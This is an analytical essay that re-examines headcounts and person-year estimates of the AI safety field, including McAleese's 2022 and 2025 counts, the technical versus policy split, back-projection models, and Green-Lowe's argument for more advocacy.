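By Green-Lowe's count, 78 per cent of the US governance field does research and 22 per cent does advocacy. If a field had 100 technical workers and 100 non-technical ones, with 78 of the latter doing research and 22 doing advocacy, technical workers would make up 50 per cent of all workers but 56 per cent of researchers. The 56 per cent figure is more useful for judging how much research is going on, and the 50 per cent figure for judging how people spend their time.

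Grant records often don't show how much money went to research and how much to promotion. Open Philanthropy's $3m grant to the Center for Responsible Innovation, for example, was for general support. MIRI's governance team both writes research papers and briefs officials.

Career advice has become more specific. 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* now has separate entries for AI policy and strategy research, AI safety advocacy, congressional staffing, policy work in the US government, and technical governance. Of these five, it marks only technical governance as a key bottleneck.

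### The case for moving people into advocacy

Green-Lowe's case begins with the idea that research on governance does nothing until somebody acts on it. He expresses the value of the field's work roughly as

value = Q × P

where Q is the quality of its policy ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. If P is close to zero, better ideas hardly matter.

Green-Lowe then ranks activities by how far removed they are from changing AI developers' incentives. Officials who pass or enforce laws change those incentives directly. Advocates try to persuade those officials, and people who draft bills give the advocates something to promote. A paper commenting on a proposal is a step further away, and a paper that only classifies risks or policy options is further still. Each step can fail, so he thinks a field with fewer than 60 advocates should have very few people doing the most distant kinds of work.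 In his analogy, a crew of 1,000 builders benefits from a surveyor, but a crew of two would put up more houses if both were building.

His experience in Washington made him think that basic explanation was scarcer. People in at least five congressional offices he met with in December 2024 were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre was.

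The formula alone does not support his conclusion that advocates should outnumber researchers. If Q rose in proportion to the number of researchers and P in proportion to the number of advocates, the best division of 258 people would be an even split. That would make the product about 48 per cent higher than it is with his figures, but moving more people into advocacy would lower it. His conclusion also requires that extra research lose its value faster than extra advocacy. His analogy assumes this, and his meetings with congressional offices offer only anecdotal support for it.

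He also had a stake in the answer, because the series opened with an appeal for donations to his organisation. This does not affect the arithmetic, but it is a reason to want to see the list of names.

### The replies

Green-Lowe anticipated the objection that many researchers also talk to policymakers. If all 200 researchers spent a tenth of their time on this and were half as effective per hour as professional advocates, they would add the equivalent of 10 advocates. Research would lose the equivalent of 20 full-time researchers, leaving about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, or 2.8 to one. He considered these assumptions generous because someone who visits Washington occasionally has little chance to practise or build relationships.

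The few comments under Green-Lowe's post were mostly friendly. One reader agreed that too many people preferred remote work behind a computer, but doubted how he had assigned activities to levels. Green-Lowe replied that the exact number of levels did not matter. Another reader thought that both practical and abstract research were still very important because nobody had good enough answers yet, but that the less time remained, the more sense it made to act without them. Elsewhere in the series, Green-Lowe argued that the best existing policies were already clearly better than doing nothing.

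In April 2025, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, prompted a similar debate by suggesting that governance and outreach deserved far more resources. One commenter guessed that these topics already made up about 15 per cent of the forum's posts and were probably tied for its most popular category. Another thought that advocacy often went with poor reasoning, and that the people who mattered, such as machine learning researchers, investors and governments, already knew about the problem. The ignorance Green-Lowe found in Congress is some evidence against the last point.

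Researchers may not make good advocates. Green-Lowe concedes that the best advocates tend to be extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers, and that such people seldom choose a career of quiet reading and writing. At the end of 2025 MATS, the training programme formerly called SERI MATS, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. In governance, which fewer of the interviews covered, the main shortage was of people with both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed or how Congress differed from the executive branch. The interviewees thought people learned such things mainly by working in government. A researcher who switched to advocacy might therefore need a long apprenticeship before adding much to P.

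## The 2025 recount and what it leaves out

McAleese's September 2025 recount found 604 people doing technical work and 500 doing non-technical work, which puts the technical share at 55 per cent, down from 75 per cent in 2022. But the recount used much longer lists of organisations than the 2022 count. Counting only the listed organisations that already existed in 2022 gives a share of 57 per cent, almost the same as for 2025. Most of the fall may therefore come from a change in whom McAleese counted. Both lists also leave out most academics and many people at AI companies.

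### How McAleese made the count

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* is based on two tables, one of technical organisations and one of non-technical ones. Each row gives an organisation's founding year, category and estimated FTE staff. McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that reads web pages and writes up what it finds, and also used data from Ryan Kidd of MATS. McAleese then visited the organisations' websites and estimated staff numbers by hand.

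Headcount is easiest to estimate for small groups that work only on AI safety, because their websites usually name everyone. For AI companies, McAleese looked at research agendas and publications, and tried to count only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability. At policy institutes, often only some of the staff work on AI safety, so McAleese guessed the fraction and conceded that some guesses might be too high. Both methods can make the technical share too low, because the company counts miss people who do safety work part of the time and the institute counts may include people who do none.

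The new tables also drop the "Other" rows, which in 2022 counted people without a listed employer. Leaving those rows out of the 2022 count lowers its technical share from 76 to 72 per cent. If the 2025 tables had "Other" rows in the same proportions as in 2022, their technical share would be about 60 per cent instead of 55. Some people without a listed employer may already be counted in 2025 under training programmes such as MATS, which now have their own rows.

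### The corrections

The post first gave totals of 620 and 489. A reader then noticed that Apart Research, which organises AI safety hackathons, appeared twice on the technical list, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese replaced both with a single row of 30. This should have lowered the technical total by 20, but it fell by only 16, to 604, because the original total was 4 less than the sum of its rows.

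The non-technical total rose to 500 when McAleese increased the number of organisations from 45 to 49. The published table still lists the original 45 organisations and 489 people, so readers cannot see which four are new. The new ones may include AI companies, because McAleese promised to add more of the leading companies after a reader objected that the list included Google DeepMind's governance staff but not Anthropic's.

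The two corrections nearly cancel out, changing the combined total from 1,109 to 1,104 and the technical share from 56 to 55 per cent. The calculations below use the 604 technical and 489 non-technical people in the published tables, which also give a technical share of 55 per cent.

The technical total of 604 leaves out 25 people at three organisations that the table marks as closed in 2024: FHI, a research group at New York University, and MIRI. MIRI is still open, but McAleese ended its row on the technical list in 2024 and added it to the non-technical list, under advocacy. Its change of strategy therefore removes 10 people from the technical total and adds 5 to the non-technical total. Five looks too low, because MIRI's communications team alone is larger.

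### Using one list for both years

The founding years allow a comparison of 2022 and 2025 using the same list. The middle row of this table covers only organisations founded by 2022. It includes the three that closed in 2024, because they were still doing technical work in 2022.

| | Technical | Non-technical | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's 2022 count | 277 | 86 | 76% |
| 2025 tables, organisations founded by 2022 | 386 | 294 | 57% |
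| 2025 tables, all active organisations | 604 | 489 | 55% |

On the 2025 list, the technical share falls by less than two percentage points between 2022 and 2025. The organisations founded since 2022 employ 243 technical and 195 non-technical people, so about 55 per cent of their staff are technical. They include the European AI Office and PauseAI, but also METR, Goodfire (an interpretability company) and the technical side of the UK's AI Security Institute.

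The larger difference is between the first two rows, which describe the same year. The technical figure is 39 per cent higher on the new list, while the non-technical figure is more than three times as high. This is how the non-technical total got from 86 to 489:

| | People |
|---|---|
| Non-technical total in the 2022 count | 86 |
| Higher figures for the 12 organisations on both lists | +90 |
| 13 organisations that existed in 2022 but were not on the old list | +128 |
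| "Other" row dropped | −10 |
| **Organisations founded by 2022, on the 2025 list** | **294** |
| Organisations founded in 2023 or later | +195 |
| **Non-technical total in the 2025 table** | **489** |

Nearly half of the increase of 403 is real growth, because it comes from organisations that did not exist in 2022. Another 128 people work at organisations that existed in 2022 but that McAleese did not list then. The largest of these are The Future Society with 18, the AI Objectives Institute with 16, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute with 15 each. The last two study the effects of AI on society broadly, including harms from systems already in use, and would fit poorly in the 2022 count, which covered work to reduce existential risk.

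The other 90 come from higher figures for organisations on both lists. The Centre for the Governance of AI went from 10 people to 40, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge from 4 to 25, and Epoch AI from 4 to 20. Some of this must be hiring, but McAleese may also have counted a larger share of the same staff.

Advocacy accounts for a smaller part of the change. McAleese included advocacy in the description of non-technical work in 2025 but not in 2022. The 2025 table has nine rows in the category "advocacy", with 79 people in total. Leaving them out raises the technical share from 55 to 60 per cent, which would remove about a quarter of the apparent fall. But it would also remove some real growth, since 30 of the 79 people are at PauseAI and ControlAI, two campaigning groups founded in 2023. The 2022 list already included the Future of Life Institute, which the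 2025 list classes as an advocacy group.

McAleese also cites Google Scholar tags as evidence of growth in governance. The tag "AI governance" appeared on 45 profiles in 2022 and on more than 300 by 2025, a nearly sevenfold increase and a larger one than the increase in the non-technical headcount. But scholars choose their own tags, and someone who had studied technology law for years could have added this one once the subject became popular.

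### Staff numbers from the wrong year

Using 2025 staff numbers for 2022 seriously weakens the comparison on one list. The 386 and 294 are the people who work in 2025 at organisations that were open in 2022, apart from the three technical groups that had closed by 2025. The 57 per cent share is right for 2022 only if the technical and non-technical organisations have grown at the same rate since.

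The technical share was higher in 2022 if the non-technical organisations have since grown faster than the technical ones. The 12 non-technical organisations on both lists went from 76 people to 166. If that increase was all hiring, and the other 13 grew at the same rate, the non-technical total of 294 would have been about 135 in 2022. The technical share that year would then have been 74 per cent if the technical organisations had not grown at all since, which is close to McAleese's original figure, or 66 per cent if they had grown by half.

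The organisations' ages suggest the opposite. Of the 386 technical people, 232 work at organisations founded in 2021 or 2022, including 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Apart Research, compared with only 67 of the 294 non-technical people. New organisations usually start small, so today's figures probably overstate the 2022 technical headcount by more than the non-technical one. If every organisation founded in those two years had been half its present size in 2022, there would have been 270 technical and about 260 non-technical people. The technical share would then have been 51 per cent and would have risen slightly by 2025.

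The longer list is therefore enough to explain the apparent fall, though a real fall is still possible. A real fall of 20 points seems unlikely, because it would require almost no hiring at the technical organisations that existed in 2022. It would also require the jumps at the Leverhulme Centre and elsewhere to be real, and one of the centre's researchers has disputed its 2025 figure.

The growth rates that McAleese fitted to the data, 21 per cent a year for technical staff and about 30 per cent for non-technical staff, suggest that the technical share fell by about five points between 2022 and 2025. Working back three years at these rates from 604 technical and 500 non-technical staff gives about 341 and 228 in 2022, or 60 per cent technical. This is weak evidence, because the rates are averages since 2010 and assume that each organisation has always had its present staff.

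### How much single entries matter

Several readers told McAleese that some figures looked wrong, and a few other entries could reasonably be classified differently. Correcting or reclassifying these entries would, in most cases, move the technical share by only one to four percentage points.

| Change to the 2025 tables | Technical | Non-technical | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 604 | 489 | 55% |
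| European AI Office left out | 604 | 439 | 58% |
| Leverhulme Centre at 6 instead of 25 | 604 | 470 | 56% |
| Google DeepMind at 40 instead of 30 | 614 | 489 | 56% |
| Anthropic at 119 instead of 40 | 683 | 489 | 58% |
| All four of these changes | 693 | 420 | 62% |
| All of Epoch AI as technical | 624 | 469 | 57% |
| All of Epoch AI as non-technical | 599 | 494 | 55% |
| MATS, Constellation and LISA as non-technical | 556 | 537 | 51% |

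The European AI Office is the largest non-technical entry, with a tenth of the total. It belongs there only if officials who apply a broad law on AI count as part of the AI safety field. Green-Lowe left government employees out of his US count. Applied to McAleese's tables, his rule would remove the European office and the American and British government institutes, including 50 people at the British institute who are on the technical list. The technical share would then be 58 per cent, the same as if only the European office were removed.

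The Leverhulme Centre's figure drew the most specific objection. One of its researchers wrote that the centre works broadly on AI governance, AI ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of this work concerns the governance of very advanced AI. That would reduce the entry from 25 people to about 6. The researcher added that a large part of that quarter is a group that mainly builds technical tests and benchmarks, so some of the 6 might belong on the technical list. They expected a similar problem with other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese offered to lower the Leverhulme figure, but the published table still lists 25. Cutting the figures for Leverhulme, Ada Lovelace and AI Now to a quarter would raise the technical share to 57 per cent.

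McAleese divided Epoch AI's staff between the two tables, so they aren't double counted, although the two entries add up to 25, slightly more than the 22 that Green-Lowe found. Putting all of Epoch's staff in one table makes little difference to the technical share, but moving the model testers to the non-technical list lowers it by nine points.

The last row of the table covers organisations that support researchers. MATS trains them, and Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London provide offices and run programmes. McAleese counts all 48 people at these three as technical, but counts Open Philanthropy's 15 people as non-technical, although the foundation pays for a great deal of technical research. A consistent rule would either count all support work with the research it supports or exclude it from both totals. Excluding all four organisations gives a technical share of 54 per cent.

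Readers who knew an organisation from the inside or had followed it closely mostly suggested changes that would raise the technical share. Besides the objections about Leverhulme and Google DeepMind, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI called the centre's figure of 10 a major undercount and estimated 18. McAleese had counted 25 there in 2022.

### Safety staff at AI companies

McAleese counts 90 technical people at the large AI companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. When a reader called the Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures surprisingly small, McAleese agreed that they might be too low because both companies had grown quickly.

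Arb Research's 2025 review gives good reason to think McAleese's estimates are too low. It lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, though three of them, which work on societal impacts, trust and safety, and the welfare of AI models, may not count as technical safety research. If the 40 technical safety staff McAleese estimated for Anthropic worked in the other ten, each team would have an average of four people. The review also gives "some names" for each company. It names 29 people at Google DeepMind, where McAleese estimated 30 technical safety staff in total, and 17 at OpenAI, where he estimated 15. A few of those named are advisers, managers or governance specialists, but a partial list should still be much shorter than a full one.

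Replacing McAleese's count of 85 technical people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with Glass.ai's count of 373 safety staff, which includes some at xAI, would raise the technical total to 892 and the technical share to 65 per cent. That share is probably too high, because some of the 373 may work on policy or on enforcing rules for users. The companies also employ policy staff whom McAleese left out. The published non-technical table lists 10 people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and nobody at Anthropic.

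A much larger group works on what Arb Research call iterative alignment, which means further training a finished model to bring its answers closer to what the developer wants. Most companies give this job to their post-training teams. The review estimates the effort at more than 500 FTE "in some sense". Adding 500 people to McAleese's technical total would raise the technical share to 69 per cent.

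Whether to add them depends on the question Leech raised about academics. Post-training makes a model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, which fits the definition of technical safety research used here. It also makes the model a better product, so companies would pay for it even if nobody worried about severe risks. Arb Research list several assumptions behind the hope that post-training will be enough to make much more capable systems safe, including that such systems will not learn to deceive their trainers. A count of all the work that makes current models safer should include these teams, but an estimate of how neglected the harder problems are should leave most of them out.

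### Academics

The researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected more broadly that McAleese was really counting people who work at AI safety organisations. Many academics do technical safety research without using that label or belonging to such an organisation. The researcher also said several Chinese groups were missing, including some that do call their work AI safety. McAleese agreed that the count was only a proxy for the size of the field. It would miss, for example, someone who studies language models and spends half the week on alignment and half on ordinary benchmarks.

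A 2026 study of conference papers gives some idea of how much the 2025 recount leaves out. The researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences, between 2019 and mid-2026. Based on titles and abstracts, the model classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety papers. The researchers then checked the affiliations and acknowledgments in the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders.

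| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 8.3% |

Only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with an available text had a visible connection to the organisations that a list like McAleese's is likely to include. The share fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954, or 16 per cent, in 2026. The compilers estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only to about 17 per cent. So most of the recent growth in safety papers comes from researchers with no visible connection to these organisations.

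The number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, while McAleese's technical headcount doubled. Part of the difference may be a change in wording. The classifier read only titles and abstracts, and an author who would once have described a paper as robustness work may now use the word "safety" there. The compilers also say that the line between safety and neighbouring subjects, such as fairness or false statements by models, is fuzzy. They did not rate each paper's relevance to extinction or other extreme risks, because language models had proved poor at judging it.

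Paper counts cannot be converted directly into headcounts. In 2026 there were more than five safety papers with no link to a safety organisation for every one with a link. If authors outside these organisations wrote as many conference papers per head as those inside, the same ratio would apply to people, adding over 3,000 to McAleese's 604. That estimate is probably far too high, because safety organisations publish much of their work as reports and blog posts, and many outside authors write one safety paper among several on other subjects.

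The study does not show how the field is divided between technical and policy work. Only 34 of the 2,328 papers, or 1.5 per cent, are about policy, governance, strategy or forecasting. This share understates policy work because policy researchers seldom submit their work to machine learning conferences.

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), covers far more of the literature than the conference study. ETO trained a machine learning model to find safety-related articles in a very large collection of academic writing, and found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 per cent of all AI research. The conference study found 215 from 2019 to 2023, just under 1 per cent of the papers it covered. The safety share is only about twice as high in ETO's data, so most of the gap between 215 and 45,000 comes from ETO searching many more journals and conferences.

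ETO deliberately used a very broad definition of safety that includes security and related concerns, and it warns that its model sometimes includes articles it should not. Its count of 45,000 articles therefore does not measure work on severe risks. But the data show where a list of organisations is likely to have gaps. The three largest producers of safety-related articles are Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and Tsinghua University in Beijing is fifth. McAleese's technical table has no row for Tsinghua, and its only entry from Carnegie Mellon is the group of one professor, Vincent Conitzer. ETO's data omit articles published only in Chinese, so they probably also understate Chinese work.

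Academics are missing from the non-technical list as well. One reader told McAleese that social scientists were now producing a gigantic literature on AI governance, including on policies to prevent extreme risks. At least 300 people use the governance tag on Google Scholar, which also suggests a gap, since McAleese's table has no row for independent scholars. If all the missing academics were added, the technical share would stay at 55 per cent only if they were split between technical and non-technical work in the same proportion as the people already counted. The share would probably rise, since the evidence for uncounted technical work is much stronger, but nobody has counted the policy researchers in the same way.

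### Estimates since September 2025

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a newer headcount that separates technical from non-technical workers. People who need a current number mostly quote McAleese's figure of 1,100 or a rough estimate by 80,000 Hours.

80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* cites the figure of 1,100 but suggests it may be too low, because it counts only people at organisations that explicitly call their work AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on major risks from AI, though not all of them on AI systems that might seek power. It doesn't say how it reached this figure or how many of these people do technical research.

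The same page says that the field has clearly grown a lot since 80,000 Hours estimated about 300 people in 2022. The change of method certainly exaggerates the increase from 300 to 1,100, which is nearly fourfold. The 300 was an early figure that Hilton soon revised to 400, and McAleese's 2025 tables list 680 people at organisations that existed in 2022. Growth from 680 to 1,093 is 61 per cent, which is probably too low because it leaves out any hiring at those organisations since 2022.

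80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* separately puts the number of people researching AI alignment and control at probably around 1,000. Control means getting useful work out of an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. The figure is about two thirds higher than McAleese's 604, although alignment and control are only part of technical safety research.

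Dividing this 1,000 by the "few thousand", which gives a third or a half, does not measure the technical share of the field. The larger figure covers more risks, including misuse of AI, and many of the people working on those have technical jobs, for example in computer security. Dividing 1,000 by the sum of 1,000 and McAleese's 489, which gives 67 per cent, would combine a generous estimate of technical workers with a narrower count of non-technical ones.

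Todd wrote in an online comment that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone exceptionally good at predicting events, but had not published them. Todd was confident, from knowing the organisations in the field, that thousands of people worked on misalignment, not tens of thousands. This is higher than the career guide's figure of about 1,000, perhaps because it includes people who work on misalignment without doing research.

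One of McAleese's readers reached a similar conclusion because McAleese's new figures for past years were consistently higher than the old ones, which suggested that earlier counts had missed people. If that pattern continued, the reader suggested, the true number for 2025 might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than the count, or between about 1,650 and 2,200. McAleese replied that the older figures had risen partly because of a different way of estimating past staff numbers and partly because the list was longer. Only the longer list suggests that the 2025 count is still missing people.

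Technical research may have grown faster than policy work in 2026, judging by the number of people in training. A review of the field's hiring and training from that spring projected that research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates during the year. Its author guessed that the number from governance and policy fellowships was in the mid-hundreds. If that number was 500 and all the research fellows were technical, about 80 per cent of the trainees were technical, compared with 55 per cent of the people in McAleese's tables. The true proportion may be lower, because the review's sources did not always say whether "research" included policy research.

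Many fellows will not find jobs in the field, partly because organisations already have trouble finding enough senior researchers to supervise newcomers. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its participants before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but it is among the most prestigious programmes. Even if only a quarter of 2,000 technical fellows found full-time research jobs, they would add 500 people to McAleese's 604.

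## Adding up past effort and quoting it as technical research

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later did alignment research at OpenAI, compared about 300 alignment researchers with at least 100,000 machine learning researchers, a ratio of roughly one to 300. The 300 was McAleese's 2022 figure for technical workers. Aschenbrenner left out McAleese's 100 non-technical workers, so both groups did technical research. Including them would have made the ratio one to 250.

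The same post makes a looser comparison between the roughly seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team and the company's roughly 400 employees. Aschenbrenner noted that not all of the employees were researchers.

### A growth rate borrowed from the technical side

In March 2024 somebody asked on the Effective Altruism Forum what had become of the figure of 400. McAleese answered with an update:

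400 × 1.28^1.5 ≈ 580

McAleese had estimated the 28 per cent yearly growth rate in 2022 for technical researchers only. Applying it to the 300 technical people gives 434. The other 100 needed a separate rate, which McAleese did not have at the time. McAleese later estimated 30 per cent for non-technical work, which would have given 148 of them and a total of 582, so using the 28 per cent rate for everyone barely changed the total.

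The figure of 580 covers everyone in the field in early 2024, while the 604 in McAleese's 2025 recount covers only technical workers. Anyone who took both as counts of safety researchers would conclude that the field had barely grown in 18 months.

### Chatbot estimates of 25 years of work

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an essay from March 2026, estimates a cumulative total of about 3,600 to 27,000 person-years of work on AI safety since 2001, with a geometric mean of about 10,000. It compares this total with the work that made steam engines safe and the work that put people on the Moon. If AI safety looks about as far along as rocketry did after the same number of person-years, the whole problem may be about as big as Apollo.

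The author got these figures from chatbots, which relied mainly on McAleese's 2025 data. Most of the estimates use wider criteria than McAleese's and include part of the working time of anyone who spends more than a quarter of it on safety.

| Criteria and sources | Chatbot | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's criteria | Claude | 5,000 to 7,500 |
| Wider, mainly McAleese's data | ChatGPT | 3,500 to 7,900 |
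| Wider, mainly McAleese's data | Claude | 3,800 to 12,600 |
| Wider, with added web research | Claude | 4,500 to 12,000; 5,300 to 8,700 |
| Wider, with added web research | ChatGPT | 9,000 to 23,000; 12,000 to 26,000 |

The published range runs from the lowest to the highest of the wider estimates, plus 100 to 1,200 person-years for research on how neural networks learn. The author could not find a clear reason why ChatGPT's later estimates were so much higher than Claude's. The chatbots differed mostly in how much they multiplied McAleese's numbers to allow for uncounted people.

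The author never states whether the total includes policy work, though the arithmetic suggests it may. McAleese's 2025 tables yield at most about 2,900 technical person-years, and about 5,200 with non-technical staff included. Claude's estimate of 5,000 to 7,500, which is supposed to follow McAleese's criteria, fits the combined figure much better. But the essay does not show how Claude reached its estimate, and Claude may have scaled up a technical figure instead.

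The essay presents the total as the amount of alignment work done so far, so a reader would naturally assume it is all technical research. If 45 per cent of it is policy work, as in McAleese's tables, the technical part is about 2,000 to 15,500 person-years. The figure for learning theory needs no reduction, because all of that work is technical.

### Turning today's staff into a history

Nobody recorded how many people worked at each organisation in each past year. McAleese therefore used back-projection, which estimates past staff from an organisation's present size and founding year. The 2022 and 2025 posts do this differently. For an organisation founded in year F that has N staff in year T, the number of staff in an earlier year t is:

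2022 model: N × (t − F) / (T − F)

2025 model: N

The 2022 model assumes that an organisation's staff grew steadily from zero, while the 2025 model assumes that it has had its present number of staff since it opened. An organisation's total person-years under the 2025 model are therefore its present staff multiplied by its age in years, and the 2022 model gives half that total. The 2025 table lists Google DeepMind with 30 technical safety staff and a founding year of 2010, so its total is 30 × 15 = 450 person-years under the 2025 model and 225 under the 2022 model.

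*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the number of people in the field in 2015 at about 50. A reader who had been around then objected that this was too high, and remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed, blamed the assumption that staff numbers had stayed constant, and gave DeepMind as the example. DeepMind accounts for 30 of the 56 technical people in the published table for 2015. If the same organisations had instead grown steadily from zero, the figures calculated from the tables would be 22 technical and 8 non-technical people that year, a total that matches the reader's maximum of 30.

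Figures that people gave for other years also favour steady growth, at least until 2021.

| Year | Other estimates of technical workers | Steady growth | Constant staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 25 to 36, implied by Farquhar's spending data | 26 | 108 |
| 2018 | around 50 | 44 | 134 |
| 2020 | about 50 | 70 | 154 |
| 2021 | fewer than 100 | 87 | 264 |
| 2022 | 197 at listed organisations | 132 | 386 |

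The constant-staff figures are two to four times too high throughout. By 2022 the steady-growth figure is too low because, as McAleese told the same reader, some organisations grow quickly and then stop. Redwood Research had 12 people on McAleese's 2022 list and has 10 on the 2025 list, but assuming steady growth would put its 2022 staff at two or three.

DeepMind's own figures are lower than both models for most of its history. It had three or four safety researchers at the end of 2016, when steady growth gives 12. In August 2024, in a discussion of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a DeepMind employee put its safety teams at 30 to 50 people, depending on who is counted. The teams had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent in 2024 up to that point. Taking 40 as the middle of the range and working backwards gives 29 people at the start of 2024 and 21 at the start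 of 2023. Joining these points with straight lines, and assuming no growth after August 2024, gives about 160 person-years up to the middle of 2025. That is about a third of the constant-staff figure, even though it ends with 40 people instead of 30. The main error is the starting date, because DeepMind existed for about five years before anyone counted safety researchers there.

### The revised past and the missing people

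The reader who suspected that the 2025 count was 50 to 100 per cent too low had noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had all gone up. The 2016 estimate, for example, had risen from fewer than 50 technical researchers to more than 100. McAleese attributed the increases to the longer list and the new growth model.

For 2016 the change of model explains the whole revision.

| Technical workers in 2016 | 2022 list | 2025 list |
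|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 25 | 26 |
| Constant staff | 110 | 108 |

McAleese added some organisations that existed in 2016, but gave lower staff numbers for others, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The 2016 figures therefore provide no evidence that the 2025 count is too low. There is other evidence that it is, from company staff and academics. Some of the missing people do policy work. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum named three non-technical organisations that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* had missed: Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations.

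The growth model also affects how fast the field seems to be growing. McAleese's estimate of 21 per cent a year for technical safety was fitted to constant-staff numbers, which are too high in the early years and so understate growth. If staff numbers are assumed to grow steadily instead, the same tables give 87 technical people in 2021 and 580 in 2025, or about 60 per cent a year. That rate is too high, because it treats organisations that opened with a full team as if they had started with nobody. One reader compared the 21 per cent with their own figure of 30 to 40 per cent for AI capabilities and remarked that safety was growing more slowly. Safety may in fact have grown as fast as capabilities or faster, but these tables are not enough to tell.

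### Person-years in the 2025 tables

Multiplying each organisation's staff by the years since it opened gives cumulative totals. The count stops at 2024 for the three technical groups that the table marks as closed that year. The totals run to roughly the middle of 2025, because organisations open halfway through a year on average.

| | Technical | Non-technical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant staff | 2,857 | 2,375 | 5,232 |
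| Steady growth | 1,429 | 1,188 | 2,616 |

The technical share is 55 per cent under both models, because assuming steady growth halves every organisation's figure. An error in the growth model can therefore double the estimate of past work without changing the split.

A third way to get a technical total is to use the headcounts that people estimated at the time, which were 30 in 2016, 90 in 2021, 277 in September 2022 and 604 in September 2025. Drawing straight lines between these and adding about 25 person-years for the period before 2015 gives about 1,900 technical person-years, a third less than the constant-staff total and a third more than the steady-growth one. This is probably the best of the three totals, although the increase from 90 to 277 includes 80 people without a listed employer whom McAleese added in 2022.

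Any such total soon goes out of date. If technical staff kept growing at 21 per cent a year after the middle of 2025, they would add about 1,050 person-years by the end of 2026, compared with only 387 in all the years up to 2021 under the steady-growth model.

### How large each correction is

Each correction multiplies the total, so the order in which one applies them does not matter.

| Correction | Multiplies the total by |
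|---|---|
| Removing non-technical work | 0.55 |
| Replacing constant staff with steady growth | 0.50 |
| Replacing constant staff with estimates from the time | 0.67 |
| Using Glass.ai's count of safety staff at AI companies | up to 1.5 |
| Adding 50 to 100 per cent for missing people | 1.5 to 2 |

Removing policy work changes the total about as much as changing the growth model does. Removing it while still assuming constant staff gives 2,857 technical person-years, which may still be twice the true number for the listed organisations. Doubling the steady-growth figure to allow for people missing from the count also gives 2,857, so the errors from assuming constant staff and leaving people out would cancel exactly.

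The allowance for people missing from the count should be smaller for past work than for the present headcount. Glass.ai's estimate, which Mint published in March 2026, describes the companies after years of rapid hiring. The share of safety papers by authors with no visible link to safety organisations has also risen steeply. Suppose the field had 604 uncounted technical people in 2025, as many as McAleese counted, and that this group had grown steadily from zero in 2022. Including them would double the headcount but add only about 900 person-years of past work, less than half of 1,900.

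Removing policy work from the essay's total is worthwhile even though the total's uncertainty is larger than any of these corrections, with an upper end 7.5 times its lower end. The range allows for error in both directions, but including policy work in a technical total always makes it too high, which raises both ends of the range. The author uses the lower end to argue that AI safety has already taken too much work to be trivial, and that argument would survive the correction because 2,000 person-years is not trivial either.

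### The case for taking policy work out

The strongest reason to adjust is that the safety total is often compared with a count of technical researchers alone. Using Aschenbrenner's figure of 100,000 machine learning researchers, there are about 166 for each of McAleese's 604 technical safety researchers, but about 91 per person if the combined total of 1,104 is used. Aschenbrenner's figure is from 2023, so neither ratio is current, but a newer figure would change both by the same proportion.

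Arguments about how hard alignment is also need a total for technical research alone. Aschenbrenner thought the lack of progress was almost no evidence against the problem being solvable, because the effort so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The essay's author starts from progress instead, guessing that the field is 10 to 20 per cent of the way to a solution. Both judgments relate the amount of research done to the progress it has produced. An organiser at PauseAI may do more to reduce the risk than another researcher would, but a year of campaigning provides no evidence about whether a method for controlling AI will work.

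Growth in the total also misrepresents growth in technical research when the technical share changes. McAleese's rounded totals rose from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, an increase of 175 per cent, while the technical figure doubled. Quoting 175 per cent as the growth in technical research would overstate that growth even if both counts were exact.

### The case for leaving it in

Some early non-technical work helped to create the technical field. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which presents the 2026 dataset of 323 events, treats the conference as the turning point that brought in Open Philanthropy, the field's first big donor. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety then rose from $1.19m in 2015 to $6.56m in 2016 and $43.2m in 2017. A count that excludes conferences and strategy papers would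 leave out some of the work that made this research possible.

The sequence of events does not prove that the conference caused the spending, and $30m of the 2017 total was a single grant for OpenAI's general support. The broader point is still reasonable, because researchers at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had to work out what might go wrong with a very capable system before anyone could look for a technical solution.

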